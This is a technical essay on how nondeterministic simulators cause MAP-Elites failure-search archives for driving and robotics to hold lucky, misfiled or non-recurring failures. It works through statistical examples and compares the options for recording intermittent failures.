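# Noisy behavior descriptors and the reproducibility of failures archived by quality-diversity search

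## How a failure archive is built and where randomness enters

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that look for many good solutions that differ along dimensions the user chooses in advance. These methods return a collection of solutions, called the archive, whereas an ordinary optimizer returns only the best one. Researchers have used them to design objects, generate video game levels and find different ways for a robot to walk. In failure search, the algorithm looks for test situations in which a robot, driving system or other agent does badly, and sorts them by type of situation or outcome.

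Most quality-diversity algorithms assume that repeating a test gives the same result, but with many simulators and agents it does not. The archive can then contain failures that do not recur and failures stored under the wrong behavior descriptor.

A varied collection of failures can be more useful than the single worst one. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested software that helps a person steer a robotic arm with a joystick. The worst scenario, in which the person pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout, is easy to find but of little use. They wanted to know how noisy a person's input can get before the robot fails, and how close two objects can be before the robot confuses them. Answering these questions requires failures from a range of conditions, which random sampling covers poorly.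 For example, two objects placed at random on a table are usually about the average distance apart, so the extremes go untested. In one of their comparisons, quality-diversity search filled 62.8% of the archive with 10,000 simulated scenarios, while random sampling filled 22.3%.

### One car, one pedestrian

For example, a tester might simulate a car meeting a pedestrian who is crossing the road. The test input is the scenario, described by four numbers: the car's starting speed, the pedestrian's starting point, the walking speed, and the moment when the pedestrian steps off the kerb. The simulator runs the scenario, and the tester's code reduces the run to three measurements. Two of them, the closest distance between car and pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment, form the behavior descriptor, which describes the kind of outcome the run had. The third is the fitness, the score that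 the search maximizes. In this example, it is a severity from 0 to 100 that rises the later the car brakes and, if there is an impact, the harder it is. More generally, Nikolaidis (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* that a failure search can use the negative of whatever score measures the agent's success.

The archive is a grid over the descriptor. If distance runs from 0 to 5 metres in bands of half a metre, and speed from 0 to 15 metres per second in bands of one, the grid has 150 cells. Each cell keeps at most one scenario, called its elite, which has the highest severity found in that cell so far.

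MAP-Elites, the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm, begins with a batch of random scenarios and then repeats a loop that Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, break into four steps:

1. The algorithm picks an entry from the archive, giving each the same chance. Say it picks a scenario in which the pedestrian steps out after 2.0 seconds and walks at 1.4 metres per second.
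2. It mutates the entry by adding small random amounts to its numbers. The pedestrian now steps out after 2.2 seconds and walks at 1.5 metres per second.
3. It runs the new scenario once and computes fitness and descriptor. The car brakes late and passes 0.4 metres from the pedestrian at 8.3 metres per second, with a severity of 72.
4. It tries to file the result. The measurements point to the cell for 0 to 0.5 metres and 8 to 9 metres per second. If that cell is empty, the scenario goes in. If it holds an elite with a severity of 65, the newcomer takes its place; an elite with a severity of 80 stays, and the algorithm discards the newcomer.

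Nikolaidis writes the mutation as θ′ = θ + σN(0, I), where θ is the list of scenario parameters, N(0, I) is a draw of Gaussian noise and σ sets the size of the step. This randomness in the search is harmless because the algorithm stores the exact parameters it produces. The problem is in the third step, where the algorithm runs the scenario once and does not rerun it later in the loop. If that run gives a severity of 72, the archive keeps 72 as the scenario's severity and replaces the entry only when another run in the same cell has a higher severity.

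### Where the randomness comes from

Testers want some of the randomness in a simulation. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) calls this intentional nondeterminism and distinguishes it from unintentional nondeterminism, which comes from bugs or from the systems underlying the simulator.

The most obvious sources of deliberate randomness are the initial state and the dynamics. The car may start a few centimetres from its mark, or the simulator may draw a new value for the road's grip in every run. This noise can affect some entries more than others. Flageat and Cully give the example of a legged robot whose joints start in random positions. If the wrong leg starts high, a controller that hops is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally.

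Sensor noise can enter through the car's own sensors or through the instruments that measure fitness and descriptor. A simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may deliberately drop some weak returns, so the car detects the pedestrian a moment later and drives differently. Noise in the measuring instruments, the case Flageat and Cully have in mind for real robots, leaves the car's behavior unchanged but makes the record wrong. For example, a pass at 0.52 metres is recorded as 0.48 and lands in the neighboring cell.

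The agent may also sample its actions. In the same situation, a driving policy might brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes an industrial case in which the system under test assigns elevators to passengers' calls with a genetic algorithm, an optimizer that works by random variation and selection. Although the elevator simulator is deterministic, the same passengers can get different elevators on a second run.

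Other people in the scenario, or an opponent in a game, can also behave randomly. Simulated drivers often follow probabilistic models because nobody can fully predict a human driver. In the running example, the pedestrian might hesitate halfway across in one run out of five.

Unintended randomness remains after all of this is removed. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, simulated scripted cars and pedestrians at a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that uses the Unreal game engine. They ran each of six tests 1,000 times with a fixed time step. When a car hit a pedestrian, the spread of positions between runs reached 59 centimetres. The worst divergence came after collisions, but with the processors loaded above 75%, even the positions of cars that hit nothing varied by more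 than a centimetre between runs. The choice of descriptor therefore matters, because the closest distance is fixed at zero on impact, while the car's resting place depends on everything that follows.

Several mechanisms can produce such differences. The operating system decides as the program runs which thread to execute first, and a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel without a guaranteed order. Rendering also affects a car that steers by camera, because a frame drawn between two physics updates can lag behind the simulated world. Some simulators schedule tasks by real time rather than simulated time, so a run depends on how fast the computer is.

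Delays between software modules have the same effect. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the planning module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, always produces the same output for the same input. At regular intervals, the planner takes the latest message it has received from each of the other modules. If a message about an obstacle arrives slightly late, the planner uses the older one and may choose a different path, so runs of the whole system can still diverge.

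Floating-point arithmetic is a more disputed source of nondeterminism. Computers round fractional numbers after every operation, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among the probable causes of nondeterminism. Chance and colleagues consider this a misconception, since the rounding errors are identical on every run if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. The two views are largely compatible, because rounding errors vary only after something else, usually thread timing, changes the order of operations. The new order then produces a slightly different position, which a few seconds of traffic can turn into a different outcome.

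### What a seed fixes

Programs usually get their random numbers from a deterministic formula that starts from a given value, the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers in the same order. A tester can replay the intended randomness, such as lost lidar returns or a pedestrian's hesitation, if every component that draws random numbers accepts a seed.

According to CARLA (2020), a seed makes CARLA's background traffic repeat itself only in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the controlling program before it advances. The setup code in CARLA's *Traffic manager* tutorial combines a seed with synchronous mode and a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. The changelog for version 0.9.11 also lists a separate seed for sensor noise and a traffic option that sorts vehicles by ID and avoids race conditions, errors in which the result depends on which thread reaches shared data first.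 Sorting presumably helps because the formula produces random numbers in sequence, so two vehicles that swap places in the queue also swap numbers.

A random seed does not control thread timing, message delays or processor load, because these do not come from a random number generator. Osikowicz and colleagues used a later version of the simulator, 0.9.15, and still saw test results change in 43.6% of their scenarios.

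If the tester fixes one seed for the whole search and the simulator has no unintended randomness, every archived failure will recur when replayed with that seed. Each entry then describes a scenario together with a seed, such as a crossing with a pedestrian who hesitates in a particular way, and the failure may not occur under another seed. Replaying the original seed helps an engineer find the bug, but measuring how often the scenario leads to failure requires running it with fresh seeds.

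### Misfiling and non-recurrence

A scenario s has fitness f(s, ω) and descriptor d(s, ω), where ω stands for everything random in one run. MAP-Elites evaluates s once, with draw ω₀, and stores f(s, ω₀) and d(s, ω₀) as though they were fixed properties of s. Flageat and Cully treat both as probability distributions and call the resulting problem Uncertain Quality-Diversity, in which the search should maximize expected fitness.

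Suppose a tester reruns the scenario from the example 20 times. In 17 runs the car brakes in good time and passes between 1.5 and 2 metres away at 4 to 5 metres per second. In the other three it repeats the near miss. The entry is misfiled, because most of its runs fall outside its cell. It is also a case of non-recurrence, because the failure usually does not happen again. Its recurrence rate, the share of fresh runs that reproduce the failure, is 3 in 20, or 15%.

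The two errors often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Osikowicz and colleagues show two replays of a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car on a motorway. In one, the other vehicle accelerates ahead first, and the severe collision that follows ends the drive. In the other, it stays behind for longer, the collision happens at a lower relative speed, and the car recovers and finishes the route. Both replays include a collision, but they could fall in different cells of a grid that has impact speed as one axis.

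Huai and colleagues report a failure that did not always recur in an Apollo scenario generated by another team's tool. The car sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a vehicle waiting at a red light, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 simulations. Testers call a scenario flaky when its result changes between runs even though nothing in the scenario has changed.

A failure archived in the correct cell may also not recur. At a crossing, for example, the closest distance and the speed might always fall in the same cell, but the car might brake late enough to count as a failure in only one run out of ten.

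The chance that noise puts an entry in the wrong cell depends on the width of the cells and on where in its cell the scenario belongs. Suppose the closest distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and cells are half a metre wide. If the average lies in the middle of a cell, about 1% of runs fall outside it. If the average lies 5 centimetres from an edge, about 31% do. A shift into the adjacent cell matters little to someone reading the archive, but a shift from a safe pass to a near miss changes what the entry means.

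### Descriptors from the input and from the outcome

Noise can misfile an entry only if the descriptor depends on what happens in the run. Suppose the tester replaces closest distance and speed with the pedestrian's starting point and walking speed. Both are part of the scenario, so the descriptor is d(s), which does not depend on ω, and every rerun lands in the same cell. The severity f(s, ω) still varies, so non-recurrence remains. An archive entry can correctly list the pedestrian's walking speed as 1.5 metres per second and still record a collision that hardly ever happens.

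Fontaine and Nikolaidis used descriptors of both kinds. One is the distance between the object that the simulated person wants and the nearest other object, ‖g_H − g_N‖, where g_H and g_N are the objects' positions on the table. Another is how far the person's path strays from a straight line, √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where each d is the sideways shift of one waypoint. The search sets the positions and shifts before the run starts, so the robot's actions can't change either value. A third descriptor is an estimate of how rational the person is, computed from the arm's movements and the joystick commands during the run. The commands depend on where the arm is, so if the robot sampled its actions, this estimate would vary from run to run. So would the fitness, which is the time until the robot reaches the right object. Their scenarios were deterministic, so this variation did not affect their results,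 and they left robots and people that act randomly to future work.

Because input descriptors spread the archive over different conditions, two cells may hold the same failure under slightly different circumstances. A tester who wants to see different kinds of outcome, such as slow scrapes and fast near misses, has to measure the outcome and accept noise in the descriptor. Input descriptors can also easily become noisy, for example if the simulator shifts the pedestrian's starting point at random and the tester computes the descriptor from the shifted position.

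### Reproducibility and robustness

Reproducibility is how tightly an entry's results cluster across repeated runs in the same random environment. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) defines it separately for fitness and for the descriptor, in each case as the inverse of spread, so a large standard deviation means low reproducibility. Used alone, the word normally refers to the descriptor. Reproducibility distinguishes entries only when noise affects them unequally. If the only noise is a fitness measurement error with the same distribution for every entry, all entries are equally reproducible. In the car example, by contrast, a pedestrian who steps out far ahead of the car produces much the same run every time, while one who steps out just as the car reaches its last chance to brake may produce a stop or a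 collision.

Robustness concerns an environment that has changed. Flageat and colleagues give the example of friction levels that the search never included. Suppose the search varies the road's grip slightly around that of dry asphalt. A near miss that recurs across those small variations is reproducible. Whether it also happens on ice or in a different simulator is a question of robustness, which reruns on dry asphalt can't answer. The tester can make ice a matter of reproducibility instead by including it in the random environment from the start, which roboticists call domain randomization. Reruns then cover ice as well, but the outcomes will probably spread over more cells.

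## Theory: why single runs fill an archive with lucky and misfiled entries

MAP-Elites looks for the archive with the highest QD-score, which is the sum of the fitness values of all entries. If entry i of archive A has fitness fᵢ and descriptor dᵢ, the goal is

max Σ fᵢ over all i in A, with every dᵢ inside cellᵢ.

With a random simulator, this sum depends on which run of each scenario the algorithm happened to record. For Uncertain Quality-Diversity, Flageat and Cully therefore change the goal to

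max Σ E[fᵢ] over all i in A, with every E[dᵢ] inside cellᵢ.

Here E[fᵢ] is the expected fitness, the average over an unlimited number of runs, and E[dᵢ] is the expected descriptor. The two goals are identical without randomness, but MAP-Elites still adds up recorded values when runs are random, so it counts an unusually severe run, or one that ends in an unusual place, as progress.

The expected descriptor can be misleading. For example, the pedestrian scenario produced 17 safe passes and three near misses in 20 runs. If the safe passes average 1.75 metres and 4.5 metres per second, and the near misses 0.4 metres and 8.3 metres per second, the overall average is about 1.55 metres and 5.1 metres per second. That point lies in the cell for 1.5 to 2 metres and 5 to 6 metres per second, where none of the 20 runs ended. Flageat and Cully warn about this problem for outcomes that fall into separate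 groups. The median of each measurement would fall in the cell of the 17 safe passes. In their later work on reproducibility, Flageat and colleagues define the goal so that the user can choose the mean, the median or another estimate.

### Equal and unequal noise

Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, write the score from one run as f(x) + ε(x), where f(x) is the true fitness of scenario x and ε(x) is the error in that run. The distribution of the error may depend on x, in which case the noise is called heteroscedastic and the scenarios with the widest spread get more than their share of extreme results. Otherwise, every scenario is equally likely to get lucky by a given amount.

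*Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) gives another example, a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane and has many joints. The descriptor is the position of the hand, and many combinations of joint angles bring the hand to the same point. In one of the paper's tasks, a single joint receives a random error, which rotates the part of the arm beyond that joint. The same error moves the hand less when the hand is closer to the joint, and does not move it if the arm folds back so that the hand rests on the joint.

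The next calculations assume equal noise, which is enough to produce both lucky and misfiled entries. Unequal noise adds a bias toward erratic scenarios.

### The best of many runs

Suppose n different scenarios end up in the same cell, all with a true severity of 60, and that the severity measured in a single run has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8. MAP-Elites keeps the highest of the n measurements. Measured in standard deviations from the true value, the chance that all n measurements lie below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With φ as its density, the expected value of the highest measurement is

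∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

This comes to 1.54 standard deviations for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The archive would on average record the elite's severity as 72, 80 and 86, while fresh runs of the same elite would still average 60. Although each measurement is unbiased on its own, choosing the highest one overrates the elite.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for people who rank options by uncertain estimates and pick the top one. In a 2007 correction to some of the paper's numbers, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the overrating shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, so a cell full of equally good scenarios is an unfavorable case.

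The size of this reduction is easy to work out if the true values also follow a normal distribution. Let τ be their standard deviation, σ that of the noise and cₙ the figure for n equal options, such as 2.51 for n = 100. The winner is then overrated by

cₙ · σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

For 100 scenarios whose true values vary as much as the noise, the overrating falls from 2.51 to 1.77 noise standard deviations. If the true values vary three times as much as the noise, it falls to 0.79. MAP-Elites often works close to the unfavorable case of equal true values, because mutation makes many candidates for a cell near copies of each other.

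*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the standard correction in decision analysis, which is to specify a prior distribution for the true values and use Bayes' rule to discount the estimates. MAP-Elites does not apply this correction.

### Why keeping the best does not correct the error

Because MAP-Elites never reruns an elite, the severity recorded for a cell can only rise.

Among equally good scenarios, the kth to arrive in a cell has a 1 in k chance of setting a new record, because each of the k measurements is equally likely to be the highest. Over 1,000 arrivals, the cell will have an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, different elites. Each replacement raises the recorded severity without making the archived scenario any more dangerous, so the search appears to improve steadily when judged by its QD-score.

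A better scenario may also fail to enter the archive. Suppose the elite's true severity is 60 but its recorded severity is 80. A new scenario with a true severity of 70 replaces it only if its single run scores above 80, which happens about 11% of the time. If it does get in, its recorded severity is more than 10 points too high, and the next scenario has to beat that higher score. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes this escalation, in which only luckier and luckier entries can displace lucky ones until the fitness values in the archive become unrealistic.

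There is a theoretical result that points the other way. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied a very simple search that keeps one string of n zeros and ones, changes it at random and accepts the new string if it scores at least as high. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 110111 scores 2. With probability q, the evaluation sees the string with one random bit flipped. Earlier theory had shown that if the search re-evaluates the current string at every comparison, it becomes extremely slow once the noise rate grows faster than (log n)/n². Antipov and Doerr proved that without re-evaluation, and with mutations that flip one bit, the search needs on average at most

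(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

steps to find the best string and score it correctly. For a string of 100 bits, this limit is 10,000 steps without noise and about 60,000 when noise disturbs half of all evaluations. A lucky score does little harm here because an overrated string has exactly one zero among the bits that counted as ones. Flipping that bit produces a string that really deserves the stored score.

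Antipov and Doerr are optimistic that the result extends to other problems in which mutation changes the score more than noise does. The result weakens the claim that a lucky value must block a search for good, but it depends on solutions whose true scores can reach the lucky value. If no scenario in a cell has a true severity above 75, only another lucky run can replace a stored 86. The theorem also concerns finding one best solution, whereas a tester needs a correct severity and descriptor in every cell of the archive.

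For MAP-Elites, experiments favor the pessimistic view. Flageat and Cully compared several algorithms on four simulated robot tasks and measured how much of the recorded QD-score disappeared after they reran every entry 512 times. MAP-Elites lost the largest share on every task except Ant, where a random-search baseline lost at least as large a share. On a walking task, random search even had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites after the reruns. Flageat and Cully's explanation is that MAP-Elites keeps testing similar solutions until one gets a lucky run, while random search spreads its attempts over unrelated ones.

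### How often a run lands in the wrong cell

A general formula gives the chance of misfiling for any cell width and any position in the cell. Consider one axis with cells of width w, and a scenario whose expected descriptor lies at distance x from the left edge of its cell. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the chance that a run lands in that cell is

Φ((w − x)/σ) − Φ(−x/σ).

If the noise has a standard deviation of half the cell width, for instance 25 centimetres in the closest distance with half-metre cells, the formula gives a scenario in the exact centre of its cell a Φ(1) − Φ(−1), or 68%, chance of being measured there. With two descriptor axes and independent noise of the same relative size on each, both measurements must fall within the cell, so the chance drops to 0.68², or 47%. In a two-dimensional grid, more than half the runs of even a perfectly centred scenario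 therefore land outside its cell.

Few scenarios are perfectly centered. Averaging the formula over all positions in the cell gives

2Φ(a) − 1 − (2/a)(φ(0) − φ(a)), where a = w/σ.

For a = 2, this is 61% on one axis and 37% on two. The result depends strongly on cell size, as the following values show.

| Cell width | Centered, one axis | Centered, two axes | Average position, one axis | Average position, two axes |
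|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 95% | 91% | 80% | 64% |
| 2σ | 68% | 47% | 61% | 37% |
| σ | 38% | 15% | 37% | 14% |
| σ/2 | 20% | 4% | 20% | 4% |

Below a certain cell size, the extra detail a finer grid gives about how the agent fails is mostly noise. Halving the cell width on both axes means that a scenario whose measured behavior varies between runs can land in four times as many cells, so the archive can look more diverse even though the search has found nothing new.

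Averaging N runs reduces the standard deviation only by a factor of √N, so a tester who halves the cell width needs four times as many runs per scenario to keep the same filing accuracy. Flageat and colleagues built a benchmark task to show this difficulty. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a noise standard deviation above 0.1, they report that most descriptor estimates from fewer than 100 runs end up in the wrong cell. If both axes run from 0 to 1, each cell is 0.01 wide, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 the average of 100 runs still has a standard deviation of 0.01. This is the case in the third row of the table, where about 14% of estimates are in the right cell.

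These percentages describe single runs or averages before the archive selects among them. The share of misfiled entries in a finished archive can be higher, because the archive selects for severity. Suppose the noise is again half a cell wide on one axis, and the scenarios in one cell are truly more severe than those in the next. A scenario at the center of the more severe cell lands in the less severe one in about 16% of its runs. After ten runs of near copies, the chance that at least one has landed there is 82%. That copy tends to stay in the archive because it is more severe than the scenarios that belong in the cell.

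Flageat, Huber and colleagues give an example with a legged robot. Because of a faulty sensor reading, the algorithm records a controller that uses all four legs as one that walks on three. This controller is faster than any that really walks on three legs, so it replaces the correct entry in the cell for three-legged gaits. A user who needs such a gait, perhaps because the robot has damaged a leg, then finds a controller that doesn't work.

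### The bias toward erratic entries

When some scenarios are noisier than others, the search also favors the noisier ones. Suppose two scenarios have the same average passing distance from the pedestrian, 1.75 metres, which is the center of the cell for 1.5 to 2 metres. The standard deviation is 25 centimetres in one and 50 in the other. The less noisy scenario lands in the cell for 0.5 to 1 metre in about 0.13% of runs, and the noisier one in about 6%, which is 45 times as often. If few scenarios really produce such close passes, the noisier one will probably fill the cell.

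Variation in fitness has a similar effect. For example, a steady scenario might have a true severity of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic one a true severity of 50 with a standard deviation of 15. In a single comparison, the erratic scenario wins about 26% of the time. But if the search tests ten near copies of each, the expected best result is about 68 for the steady group and 73 for the erratic group. Testing more copies of each increases the advantage of the erratic group, even though its true severity is lower.

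Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, came across this bias while using MAP-Elites to find controllers for a simulated drone swarm. The drones had to explore an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter. Performance on these three tasks formed the descriptor, which was divided into a grid of 10 by 100 by 10 cells. They calculated fitness directly from the controller's parameters, so a controller's fitness was the same in every run and only its descriptor was noisy.

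Engebraaten and colleagues reran selected controllers 1,000 times each. Many archived positions lay at the far edge of the controller's range of outcomes, especially at the borders of the archive. They suggested that MAP-Elites may favor controllers with high variance, which occasionally reach a hard-to-fill cell by chance. Fitness did not vary, so a controller with high fitness kept its full score in every cell it happened to reach.

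They also took an archive of 2,937 entries built from single runs, reran each entry 100 times, and refiled it by its average results. Only 700 entries (23.8%) remained. Most of the lost entries had presumably moved into cells that other entries already occupied. Equal noise could also shrink an archive in this way, so the drop is evidence of misfiling in general, and the positions at the edge are better evidence for the bias.

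Flageat and Cully later compared how much the descriptors of archived entries varied over repeated runs. On Walker and Ant, the two tasks in which noise affected some controllers more than others, MAP-Elites kept less reproducible entries than the algorithms that keep rerunning their archived solutions. The random baseline did too, and on Ant its entries were even less reproducible than those of MAP-Elites, so optimization is not the only cause. Under either method, an erratic solution can reach a remote cell by chance, and random search seldom finds anything to replace it.

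MAP-Elites files each scenario by the result of a single run, so close copies of one erratic scenario can fill many cells and make the archive look more diverse than it is. Suppose a scenario's runs are spread evenly over ten empty cells. If the search tests close copies of it, it needs about 29 runs on average to fill all ten. The archive then appears to hold ten scenarios with different outcomes. Repeated reruns show that they are versions of one scenario with the same scattered results, and filing them by their averages leaves only one cell occupied.

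These copies also affect which solutions the search mutates next. If the archive has 50 entries, the ten copies receive a fifth of all mutations. Their offspring are likely to be erratic too and can spread to more cells. In their work on reproducibility, Flageat and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of the archive into a few solutions with similar behavior. In a failure search, the simulation budget then goes to variants of one unstable situation while other failures remain undiscovered.

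### A thousand rare failures and ten frequent ones

Even a search that files everything correctly can return mostly failures that usually do not recur. Suppose a tester runs 1,010 scenarios once each and archives every failure. In 1,000 of the scenarios the agent fails 5% of the time, and in the other ten it fails 90% of the time. On average, the large group produces 50 failures and the small group produces nine, so only about 15% of the 59 archived failures come from scenarios that usually fail.

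On a second run, an average of 2.5 of the 50 rare failures (5%) and 8.1 of the nine frequent ones (90%) recur. That is 10.6 of 59, or about 18%. The other 48 or so do not recur, even though the simulator works as intended and the tester has recorded every run correctly. If the tester keeps only the failures that recurred, the frequent ones make up 76% of the list.

| Scenarios that remain | Fail 5% of the time | Fail 90% of the time | Share of frequent failures |
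|---|---|---|---|
| Before any run | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After failing once | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| After failing twice | 2.5 | 8.1 | 76% |
| After failing three times | 0.1 | 7.3 | 98% |

Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of a frequent scenario by 0.9/0.05, or 18. A single failure is fairly strong evidence that a scenario fails often, but the odds start at 1 to 100 and reach only 18 to 100. Failures recur more often when the search starts with a larger share of frequent scenarios. With 100 frequent scenarios instead of ten, one run would produce 140 failures, 64% of them from frequent scenarios, and about 60% of the 140 would recur.

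The filter can lose scenarios that fail often, since each has a 10% chance of passing any given rerun. It also removes nearly all the scenarios that fail 5% of the time, and whether such a failure is noise or a finding depends on what the tester wants to know.

MAP-Elites does not apply this filter, because its replacement rule depends only on severity, not on how often the failure happens. If all 59 failures landed in one cell and their severities came from the same distribution, the surviving elite would have only a 9 in 59 chance of being a frequent failure. The search also gives rare failures many chances to appear. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a better than even chance of failing at least once in 14 runs of near copies, and a 99% chance in 100 runs.

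## Theory: what to record when a failure happens only sometimes

An archive's purpose determines whether it should include a scenario that fails in 5% of runs, or in 1%. Most research on uncertain quality-diversity comes from robotics, where each entry is a controller that somebody will later use. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a controller that makes a robot walk in only 1% of runs but stays in the archive because it succeeded in its single evaluation. A user who picks it gets a robot that nearly always fails. They also consider a controller undesirable if it runs fast 70% of the time and falls or hits an obstacle the other 30%.

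In failure search, the entries are scenarios, and the tester is looking for the bad runs. If the car hits the pedestrian in only 1% of runs, the scenario may still be a real hazard. A tester who takes an algorithm from robotics may also adopt a preference for entries that behave the same way every time, which only partly suits failure search.

Suppose the car either passes the pedestrian at 2 metres per second or hits the pedestrian at 10, and the probability of a hit is p. The standard deviation of the speed is then

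8 · √(p(1 − p)).

This is 0.8 metres per second for p = 1%, 3.7 for p = 30% and zero for both p = 0 and p = 100%. By this measure, a scenario that never fails is as reproducible as one that always fails, and the 1% scenario is more consistent than the 30% one. If the search also looks for high severity, it will tend towards scenarios that always fail. Some of these are of little use. For example, no driver could stop for a pedestrian who steps out one metre in front of a fast car. If the pedestrian steps out just as the car reaches its last chance to brake, the results will be mixed, but they may be more informative about the braking software.

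Consistency among the failing runs is still useful, because an engineer needs to know what kind of failure to look for. In the example with p = 30%, the speed varies by 3.7 metres per second over all runs but not at all over the failing runs. The tester can measure reproducibility on the failing runs alone and give the overall figure little or no weight. Flageat and colleagues argue that no single balance between fitness and reproducibility is best for everyone, so the user has to choose one.

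### Four quantities to archive

A tester who reruns a scenario can record its mean fitness, its probability of failure, the average severity of its failing runs, or the worst run seen. If failure means a collision, the mean combines two of the other quantities:

mean severity = p · (mean severity of failing runs) + (1 − p) · (mean severity of other runs).

The four quantities can rank the same scenarios very differently. In the following invented cases, severity runs from 0 to 100 as before.

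| Scenario | Probability of failure | Severity of failing runs | Severity of other runs | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss every time | 0% | none | 40 | 40 |
| Frequent slow scrape | 90% | 50 | 10 | 46 |
| Occasional hard impact | 30% | 90 | 10 | 34 |
| Rare hard impact | 1% | 95 | 10 | 11 |

Mean severity corresponds to the usual goal in uncertain quality-diversity, but it can rank a scenario that never fails above one that ends in a hard impact in 30% of runs. It also doesn't distinguish a scenario that scores 34 every time from one that scores either 10 or 90 and averages 34. The mean works well if severity measures harm that adds up over runs, such as brake wear, but a collision is a different kind of event from a long series of late stops.

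Ranking by the probability of failure puts the scrape first and the near miss last. This probability is the right quantity for a tester who wants to see one failure as soon as possible. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the fastest strategy is then to run the scenario most likely to fail repeatedly until it does. But the probability does not measure how bad the failure is, and it depends on the threshold the tester sets for failure, with a pass at one centimetre counting the same as a pass at three metres.

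Ranking by the average severity of failing runs puts a rare, hard impact first but hides how rarely it happens. Estimating that average also takes many runs. At a failure probability of 1%, it takes 1,000 runs on average to collect ten failures. An average over only one or two failures can be skewed by lucky scores, just as a single run can.

The worst run seen shows what can happen, but how bad it is depends on the number of runs. The chance of seeing the rare hard impact at least once is 10% after 10 runs, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Two scenarios are comparable on this measure only if the tester has run them equally often. MAP-Elites comes close to recording the worst run, because it keeps the highest score from many near copies.

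Recording an intermittent failure takes more than one number, and the failure probability and the severity of failing runs work well as a pair. Their product is the expected severity from failures, which is 45 for the scrape, 27 for the occasional impact and about 1 for the rare one, but a tester who stores only the product cannot recover the two values. The worst run and its seed are worth keeping as an example, so that an engineer can replay the run if the simulator allows.

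The algorithm still needs a rule for choosing the elite of each cell. A tester interested in the worst consequences could compare entries by the severity of their failing runs and require a minimum number of failures before one entry can replace another. A cell could also keep both its most frequent and its most severe failure.

### Filing a scenario with two outcomes

If the car passes at 2 metres per second in 70% of runs and hits the pedestrian at 10 in the other 30%, the mean speed is

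0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · 10 = 4.4 metres per second.

The mean falls in the cell for 4 to 5 metres per second, where no run ended, as happened with the earlier 17 safe passes and three near misses. Averaging more runs makes this more likely. The average of ten runs falls in that cell 27% of the time, and the average of 100 runs 83%. A stricter goal does not necessarily help. The method in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) maximizes the probability that an entry's runs land in its cell, but still requires the mean descriptor to lie there. In this example, the probability that a run lands in the cell containing the mean is zero.

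The median, 2 metres per second, is a real outcome, but recording it classifies the scenario as a safe pass and hides the collision. The median also jumps to 10 when hits outnumber passes. With 11 runs and a true hit rate of 30%, this happens about 8% of the time.

When there are two or more descriptor axes, even the median can describe a run that never happens. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely. The car hits the pedestrian at 6 metres per second, swerves past at a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 12, or stops 4 metres away. The median distance is 1 metre and the median speed is 6, but no run has both values. Flageat and Cully mention an alternative, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the runs, but they did not use it because finding it takes repeated approximation, which would have slowed their reruns considerably. The geometric median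 can also lie between the groups of outcomes. A tester can avoid this by choosing the actual run closest to the median, an option that Flageat and colleagues list among the estimators already in use.

Another option on their list is the mode, which for a grid means the cell where most runs land. The mode is always a real outcome, but which cell it is can depend on the grid. If the passes are spread evenly over three cells, each holds about 23% of runs. The hits all land in one cell, which holds 30%, so the scenario is stored there. With wider cells, the passes would share one cell and outnumber the hits, so the scenario would be stored with the passes instead.

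For failure search, it makes more sense to ignore the safe runs when choosing the cell. The descriptor given failure, calculated only from runs that failed, puts the example at 10 metres per second, and the stored failure rate of 30% shows that most runs do not fail. This approach needs enough failures to calculate a typical value, and it leaves out scenarios that never fail. It also has the averaging problem if a scenario fails in more than one way. If 20% of runs end in a scrape at 3 metres per second and 10% in an impact at 12, the mean over failing runs is 6, a speed at which no run failed.

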